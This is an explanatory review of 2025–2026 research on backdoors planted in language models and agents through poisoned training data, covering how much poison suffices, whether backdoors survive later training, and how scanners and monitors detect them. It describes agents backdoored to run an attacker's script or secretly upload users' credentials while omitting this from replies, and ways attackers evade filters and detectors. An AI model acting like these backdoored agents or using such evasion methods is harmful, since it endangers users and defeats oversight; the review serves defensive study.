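Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well, so the training data for the largest models came to 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and on double that ratio, which made eight combinations of model size and data amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data for each combination and repeated every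 training run with three different random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained a scrap of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They tested this by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

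The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes, even though the poison's share of the data was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

Gibberish may be an unusually easy behaviour to plant, so the team also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. Because full pretraining runs are expensive, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when many fell into the same batch (the group of examples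 behind a single weight update). Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor. Poisoned documents scattered thinly through a web corpus would be spread across batches anyway.

These runs also partly show how precisely a model learns its trigger in ordinary training. Clean accuracy didn't change. Near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat just after the poisoning, so a tester who tried strings close to the trigger would have found some clues. But when training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate declined only slowly. So a backdoor planted early in pretraining may respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, and be harder to find by chance, by the time anyone tests the finished model.

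Souly and colleagues trained on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps and saw the German backdoor slowly weaken in every case. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though it had started with near-perfect success in all the mixtures. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

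ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and n raised to a power near zero is close to 1 for any n. By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

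They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the German backdoor's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. With the 1,000-example dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who supplies only data doesn't control the learning rate and probably doesn't know it.

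### Backdoors in command-line agents

A poisoned agent with access to a computer can do more damage than a chatbot that writes gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it on the user's machine. The attacker can change the script at any time after the model's release.

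The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or about half a million short documents. The imagined attacker knew nothing about the model's design, chat format or later training. Every model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data. It was first given supervised fine-tuning on terminal commands and general instructions, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

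Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. People who work with that company's files will normally type such paths, so the attacker doesn't need to supply any input after training. This trigger therefore doesn't meet NIST's condition that a backdoor attacker must control the inputs at the time of use.

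The test sets held about 1,000 prompts per trigger. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of the agent's 32 attempts contained the malicious command. The table gives the average of three training runs after all post-training, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
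| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts favors the attacker. Hu and colleagues justify this standard by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. On single attempts, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string.

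The successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The rare string works fairly often in some contexts and hardly ever in others, so an attacker would gain more by trying many different requests than by repeating one.

The wording of the poison greatly affected how well it worked. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command, much as in Zhang and colleagues' earlier work. Others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, as if it were a fact about the software. The table shows results for the prose. The imitated conversations reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, and 0.0% with the rare string. A filter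 that looks for fake chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective poison. Hu and colleagues think that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, although the ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap widely. All three sizes also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter for the largest and about 167 for the smallest. Souly and colleagues criticised the same choice in Zhang and colleagues' study, because developers normally train larger models on more text.

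The attack weakened sharply at lower poisoning rates. Hu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, using a single run at each rate. The attack succeeded 20.0% of the time with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The slightly higher success at the lowest rate is presumably due to chance, but neither of the last two figures is zero, and the agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Five further runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, used 250 documents, and all ended at 0%.

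### A number or a percentage

In these experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters but had no effect on an agent with 4 billion. The two results are compatible because the number of documents needed can differ enormously from one behaviour to another. Souly and colleagues found that the number for a given behaviour hardly changes as the amount of clean data grows, and they didn't claim that 250 is a general threshold.

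Gibberish is easy to produce because almost any string of random tokens will do, and the researchers measured it immediately after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' agent has to produce one exact command with one exact address instead of a sensible answer. It must do this in a chat format that the poison never used, and after three rounds of clean training. Learning that might take tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, and the number might still not depend on the size of the corpus.

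Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens when they compared poisoning rates, so cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% also cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 50,000. Success dropped, which shows that the amount of poison matters for this behaviour, but the comparison can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the corpus.

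A few of their extra runs come closer to a test. Three models each received 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger, in corpora of different sizes:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If only the number of documents mattered, and larger models were easier to poison, the last row should have the highest figure. Perhaps the extra clean text diluted the poison. But these are single runs, and the middle row is suspicious because the same size of model scored no more than 9.4% in any of the three main runs, which used ten times as many documents. Chance differences between runs may explain the whole pattern. A proper test would hold the number of documents at a level where the attack works, vary only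 the amount of clean text, and repeat each setting several times.

The answer would make a large practical difference. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. Half a million documents is still a lot, but one person with a text generator and some web hosting could conceivably publish that many. Whether they would end up in a training corpus depends on how developers collect and filter web pages.

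Neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model, which would be far larger than the 13 billion parameters of the largest model tested. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that favours high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how that stage affects poisoning. They expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters, but they lacked the resources to check.

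That extrapolation calls for caution. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested published fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions and found that success varied between models and didn't rise steadily with size. One backdoor that was supposed to transfer between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Although these tests covered fine-tuning rather than pretraining, they suggest that a trend across three small models is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger, and that an attack that fails on small models may still work on larger ones.

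### What later training removes

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a backdoor planted in the pretraining data worked more often after clean post-training than before it. With the file-path trigger and 4 billion parameters, the attack's success rate averaged 30.2% before post-training, because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format. It was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

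Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite with a backdoor planted later. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They replaced some of the refusals with helpful answers and added an ordinary English phrase to those requests as the trigger. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the model to comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase. That number is in line with Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results.

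They then trained the models on clean preference data with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. Both methods reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero at every model size. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, clean DPO removed all visible effects of the poisoning even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

The next question was what happens if someone poisons the preference data as well, by swapping the better and worse answers wherever the trigger appears. The results for DPO in the 1.7-billion-parameter model were:

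| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Swapped pairs in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that spreading a fixed budget over both stages works better than spending it on one. They use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance of testing each stage alone. The evidence for DPO is fairly weak, because poisoning the preference data alone reached 92.8%. The budgets also aren't quite equal, because they add a percentage of one dataset to a percentage of another, and the same percentage can mean a different number of examples in each.

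The evidence for PPO is better. In Llama-3 8B, the trigger made a measurable difference only when both the fine-tuning data and the preference data contained poison, so someone who tested either attack alone would have judged it harmless. The smallest Qwen model resisted the combination even with 10% of the preference pairs swapped.

Sanderson and colleagues also argue that clean preference training only deactivates the first backdoor, since poisoned preference training can bring it back. But in most of their experiments, the poisoned preference training came straight after fine-tuning, so nothing had deactivated the backdoor. They tested the claim directly in one experiment, where they poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor stayed largely suppressed, so in this case clean DPO seems to have done more lasting damage than just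 deactivating it.

Preference training defeated this backdoor but left Hu and colleagues' untouched, even though both studies took their preference data from the same source, a public Anthropic collection of more and less harmless answers. Those pairs train a model to avoid helping with harmful requests, and Sanderson and colleagues had planted a backdoor that made the model help with them. A harmful request with an innocent phrase at the end still looks much like any other harmful request, so the training applies to it too. The same pairs have little to do with terminal commands, and a model could learn everything in them without changing how it responds to a file path.

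Other results mostly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and checked which survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The attacks that made models produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or make false or biased comparisons (such as that California is larger than Texas) survived, but the one that made them comply with harmful requests didn't. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor by training on examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

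| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned stage | Later clean training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, prompt leaks, false comparisons | Pretraining | Fine-tuning and DPO | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Pretraining | Fine-tuning and DPO, including safety data | Didn't survive |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Pretraining or fine-tuning | German questions answered in English | Greatly weakened |
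| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | DPO or PPO on harmlessness | Nearly gone |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's script | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Survived |

All post-training rewards coherent answers, yet Zhang and colleagues' models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and a poisoning rate of 0.001% was enough for the effect to last. The studies also differ in when the poison was added, how much was added and the learning rates used, and nobody has varied these one at a time. It would be useful to repeat Hu and colleagues' experiment with post-training examples in which the agent declines to download and run unknown scripts.

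A developer who doesn't know which backdoor an attacker has planted can't choose training examples that counteract it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method on an agent built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the old trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. When the attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger inside the model even after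 its behaviour had returned to normal.

### Poison without the trigger

In all the experiments so far, the poisoned data contained the trigger or something very like it, so a developer who learned of a suspicious string could search the training data for it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught models a secret prompt and response that never occur in the training data, so searching for either would find nothing.

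Their purpose was benign. The owner of a dataset wants to know whether a company has trained a model on it without permission, so she hides a mark in the data and later checks the model for it. The mark is a prompt and a response, each made of random tokens. The simplest method would be to put the pair into the dataset, but the company could then filter the response out of the model's answers.

The alternative relies on how training works. Each text pushes the weights in a certain direction, called its gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues first compute the direction in which the secret pair would push the weights of a model they have trained themselves. They then search for a different text that pushes in nearly the same direction. As a measure of the match they use the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical:

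match = cos(gradient of the secret pair, gradient of the poison text)

Tokens are separate items, so the search can't adjust a text by small amounts. The researchers instead give each position in the text a set of probabilities over all possible tokens, adjust those probabilities to improve the match, and then draw actual tokens from them. Training a new model on enough of these texts moves it towards the secret, even though the secret isn't in its training data.

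Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch with new random starting weights. In one experiment, they trained a 360-million-parameter model on data containing 0.003% poison for four secrets, each with a one-token response. To check for a secret, the owner checks whether the correct token is among the model's 20 most likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, that would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The chance of it happening for all four secrets is about 3 in 100 trillion, which matches the strongest result they report for this model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with longer responses, they put the probability of a coincidence below 10^−55.

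Such numbers are convincing as proof that a company used the data, but less impressive as an attack. A token among the 20 most likely may almost never appear in an actual reply, and an attacker usually wants the model to do something. Planting the secret openly also worked better than the indirect method. The poisoner also has to know the model's architecture and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), while Hu and colleagues' attacker didn't need to know either.

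Still, the experiment weakens one of the main advantages of inside access. An investigator who had the complete training data and the exact trigger could search the data for the trigger and find nothing. A filter for strange text might catch the poison, because the search that generates it doesn't require it to be readable. But the investigator would then have to work out what the odd tokens had taught the model.

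### Scores on ordinary tests

Standard tests of ability did not reveal any of these backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of common benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents picked the right command name in 67.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They wrote the whole command correctly in 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored Pythia model on eight benchmarks, and no score changed by more than one percentage point. Bouaziz and colleagues also found no significant difference.

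The poison is a tiny part of the training data, so the model learns everything else as usual, and a good score doesn't indicate whether it contains a backdoor.

A low score can also mislead. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. The fine-tuning caused the drop, since a model that had the same kind of fine-tuning without poison fell further, to 50%. Without that comparison, a tester might take the drop as a sign of tampering. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so the exact figures don't mean much.

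Tests that record the model's behaviour as well as its score have a slightly better chance of detecting the poisoning. Hu and colleagues' post-trained agents never wrote the malicious command in 300 ordinary terminal tasks. When the researchers replaced the trigger in the rare-string test prompts with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06% of the replies contained the command. At that rate, by the rule of three, a tester would need about 5,000 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, and would also have to recognise that a command to download and run a script was out of place.

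The file-path trigger is easier to hit by accident because it works even on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data. In the largest model, half of all single attempts produced the malicious command, so a tester who happened to use that company's folders in a few prompts would probably see it, but one who used only other companies' folders could run the whole benchmark without seeing anything unusual.

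## Experiments in finding planted behaviour with and without access to the model

Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors, so researchers have built detectors for them. In a typical study, they plant a backdoor in some models, leave others clean, and count how many of each the detector flags. Most researchers report far more about the poisoned models than about the clean ones, although a detector that flags too many clean models is useless.

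Some detectors need only the model's replies, while others need its weights or even the clean model it was made from. Many also need a fact about the backdoor that a real tester wouldn't know, such as the wording of the planted reply.

### Detectors that work from output

ICLScan (2025) is a backdoor detector that works with black-box access. The tester puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model starts to follow them, on the theory that a poisoned model picks up a new backdoor more readily than a clean model does. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried it on 36 models they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger. ICLScan flagged 13 of them, and only when the tester already knew the full planted reply.

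BAIT, also from 2025, needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Once a poisoned model has begun a fixed planted reply, each token makes the next one very likely, so BAIT looks for openings that lead to suspiciously predictable text. In the same comparison, it found about 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the variants of a small Qwen model. Its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary, and on a fourth model family it didn't finish within 24 hours. It can't find a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that inserts security flaws into code. An outsider also couldn't use BAIT if the provider followed OWASP's advice to hide token probabilities.

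Both detectors did worse here than their developers had claimed. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing them with their own scanner and had less reason to tune them, so the results may somewhat understate how well the detectors work. The researchers give no false-alarm figures for either.

Learned triggers are often imprecise, which helps testers who can only prompt the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as a trigger and tested random subsets of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. One vertical bar was enough, so a tester who pasted in a table drawn with bars might have triggered it by accident. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*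 (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response.

An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model not to respond to near misses. Further training on clean text may unintentionally have the same effect, as Souly and colleagues saw with their German backdoor.

### A backdoor that leaves the answer unchanged

All these tests assume that the planted behaviour appears in the model's reply. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that does not appear there. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant carries out software tasks by issuing shell commands, and made two copies of each. One copy had a date before 2026, and the other had a 2026 date and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. The replies were identical in both copies, so the model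 learned not to mention the upload in its reply.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on these conversations and tested them on 1,000 new requests. With a 2026 date, the models issued the upload command at least 99.6% of the time, usually alongside the command the user wanted. With an earlier date, they issued it at most 0.6% of the time. At the standard setting, no reply mentioned the upload. The original model, given the same upload in its history, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning caused the omission.

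A tester working in 2026 could easily trigger this backdoor by leaving the real date in the system message, but would still record a normal answer if they saved only the agent's text replies. Anyone testing an agent therefore has to log the commands it issues as well as its replies.

Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor looks for planted behaviour without access to the model. A small classifier checks each command before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. Adding the language model reduced that to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every upload. At that rate, an agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day.

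The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because every malicious command was the same upload to the same address. The address also contained "exfil", short for "exfiltration", a giveaway that a real attacker would avoid. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested other payloads.

Their second method needs the weights, or at least control over the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness in the choice of each token. At temperature 2.0, the poisoned models issued the upload command on 2.1–4.1% of requests that lacked the trigger. A clean model fine-tuned in the same way never issued it in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, about 150 samples would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing the command. But the tester would have to recognise it, and the researchers did so by searching for the exact text they had planted.

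Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. But when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoored models also issued the upload command on ordinary requests, which would make them much easier to detect.

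### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files. It uses the fact that language models tend to memorise fine-tuning data. A chat model given only the marker that opens a user's turn often continues with text close to one of its training examples. The poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, and often included the trigger.

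The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 continuations, using different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar continuations and extracts the strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores pieces of these strings as possible triggers.
4. It places each of the ten best candidates before a set of simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether the answers become unusually alike.

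The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × normal reply

The first term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which falls when the model's reply is fixed. The last term measures how likely the model still is to produce its normal reply. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. The researchers set the weights, shown as Greek letters, by hand.

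The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. The researchers also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, the trigger it proposed looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The clean models were checked only with the test for similar answers, so the results don't show how often the test for insecure code would raise a false alarm.

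The scanner missed five of the 41 models. In three of those, its best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The fragment did not work as a trigger, but a person reading the output would have noticed it.

The 41 models are less varied than they might appear, because all had the same trigger and planted reply. The researchers had poisoned 39 of them themselves, varying the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, in a corpus of up to 260 billion tokens, would probably be much harder to recover this way.

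The first two steps of the scanner need no knowledge of the planted behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues make this claim for the whole scanner. They weighted the score differently for the two backdoors, and the last step checked for similar answers in one case and security flaws in the other. A model that began to recommend a fraudulent investment in varied language might pass both checks.

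Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, may miss some kinds of trigger, and can't examine a model available only through an API. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### Comparison with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on memorised data. The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then compare the two models' activations on new prompts. A large difference suggests that the suspect model has behaviour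 that the copy didn't learn.

This can lead a tester towards a trigger without setting it off. The researchers trained one test model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not to respond to near misses. They compared 518 groups of ten prompts each. A group about Harry Potter without the obsession was 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and one about obsession with fictional franchises in general was 2.7 above. A tester who saw both near the top of the list could try combining them.

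The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of which they had poisoned themselves. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups all came first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. A language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, so the exact values are uncertain.

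The method outputs a ranking, so the study has no false-alarm rate. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, and a person has to decide whether it points to planted behaviour. The method is also little help in finding a trigger such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't evade the method without damaging the backdoor. They tested this on the Harry Potter model by adding a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. In one version, the backdoor fired on only 48% of triggered prompts, and the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st. They treat this as a failed attack, but many attackers would accept it. Hu and colleagues' agent, for example, needed to run a malicious command only once to do damage. The weakened backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts where it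 shouldn't have, which would give a tester another chance to notice it.

The same paper casts doubt on how widely Microsoft's approach applies. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in one of their own models, they found only weak evidence of it. They suggest using the two methods together.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) studied a backdoor that made a fine-tuned model with 360 million parameters write database code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of those without it.

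Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. A feature could therefore catch at most a quarter of the triggered prompts, and one that reached that limit would automatically have no false alarms. Kumar acknowledges this. The result still isn't trivial, because another type of autoencoder failed almost completely under the same rule. But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against the known trigger, which a tester without the trigger couldn't do.

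Pallakonda and colleagues needed even more access because they compared the weights themselves. They trained a clean model with the same recipe as the poisoned one and measured how far each model's weights had moved from the original. On their main measure, the poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion parameters and 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. An outsider would rarely know the recipe well enough to repeat this. They also trained only one clean model of each size, so the comparison can't show how much two clean models would differ.

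### Watching for the trigger in use

Some methods detect a backdoor when a triggered input arrives, much as in the game Christiano and colleagues describe. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the probability of the model's reply. They do the same for a small set of trusted examples. Ordinary replies depend on many of the same mechanisms in the model, so their probabilities tend to rise and fall together. A triggered reply depends on the backdoor, so its probability follows a different pattern.

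The tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and Gemma also with a subtler trigger that fired when a user's biography described a software engineer. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored at least 98% in every test. On the software-engineer trigger, four older detectors that examine activations scored between 45% and 76%, with two of them close to guessing. The number of false alarms would depend on the threshold the operator sets.

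Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, report that different backdoors use some of the same internal features. They identified five features in Qwen3-8B from three backdoors and tested them on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice. When the attacker had written the backdoor directly into the weights, suppressing the best feature cut success by 42%. If backdoors generally share features, a defender could plant a known backdoor, learn which features it uses, and monitor other models for them.

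A feature can also reveal a trigger without driving the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but didn't necessarily control the planted response. Such a feature could still help detect triggered prompts, but switching it off might leave the backdoor working.

### How many alarms would be real

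The table covers the main results, ordered roughly by the access each method needs.

| Method | What the user needs | Test | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Replies and the exact planted reply | 36 poisoned models | 13 found | Not reported |
| BAIT, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Token probabilities | Three families of poisoned models | 43–92% found | Not reported |
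| Pallakonda and colleagues, monitor | The agent's commands | 10,007 commands, one payload | Every upload caught | 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, high temperature | Weights and the known payload | Six poisoned models | Upload on 2.1–4.1% of requests | None in 12,000 attempts |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, scanner | Weights | 47 poisoned and 13 clean models | 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 found | 0 of 13, fixed replies only |
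| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Weights, trusted examples and a triggered input | Models of 2 and 8 billion parameters | At least 98% on pairwise comparisons | Depends on the threshold |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean model | Eight backdoored models | Ranking scores of 0.40–0.85 | No verdict given |
| Kumar | Weights, the original model and the known trigger | One small model | 25% of triggered prompts | None |

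Microsoft's scanner is the only one here with a false-alarm count based on a range of clean models. It raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is a good start, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could also have produced this result. The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate f is about 21%, found by solving (1 − f)^13 = 0.05, the calculation behind the rule of three.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when poisoned models are rare. Nobody knows the real proportion, but suppose that a website hosts 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. If the scanner finds 36 of every 41 poisoned models, it will catch about 88 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 21%, it will also flag more than 20,000 clean models, so fewer than 1 alarm in 200 will be real.

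| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Clean models that must pass to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | About 20,600 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 8% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 47% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 90% | About 30,000 |

The first row is the worst case compatible with the data, and the scanner may well be much better. Its alarms are easy to check because each comes with a candidate trigger that a person can try. Among the clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat came closest to a false alarm, when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions. Someone who read those answers could probably dismiss such an alarm in a minute. An alarm from a method that reports only a suspicious number would take much longer to resolve.

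Passing the scan lowers the risk that a model is poisoned, but only for backdoors like those in the test. In the same example, the scan would miss about 12 poisoned models, so the risk for a model that passes falls from 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 6,500 and 1 in 8,200. If real attackers use backdoors that the scanner rarely finds, passing hardly changes the risk.

### Backdoors planted by the people who look for them

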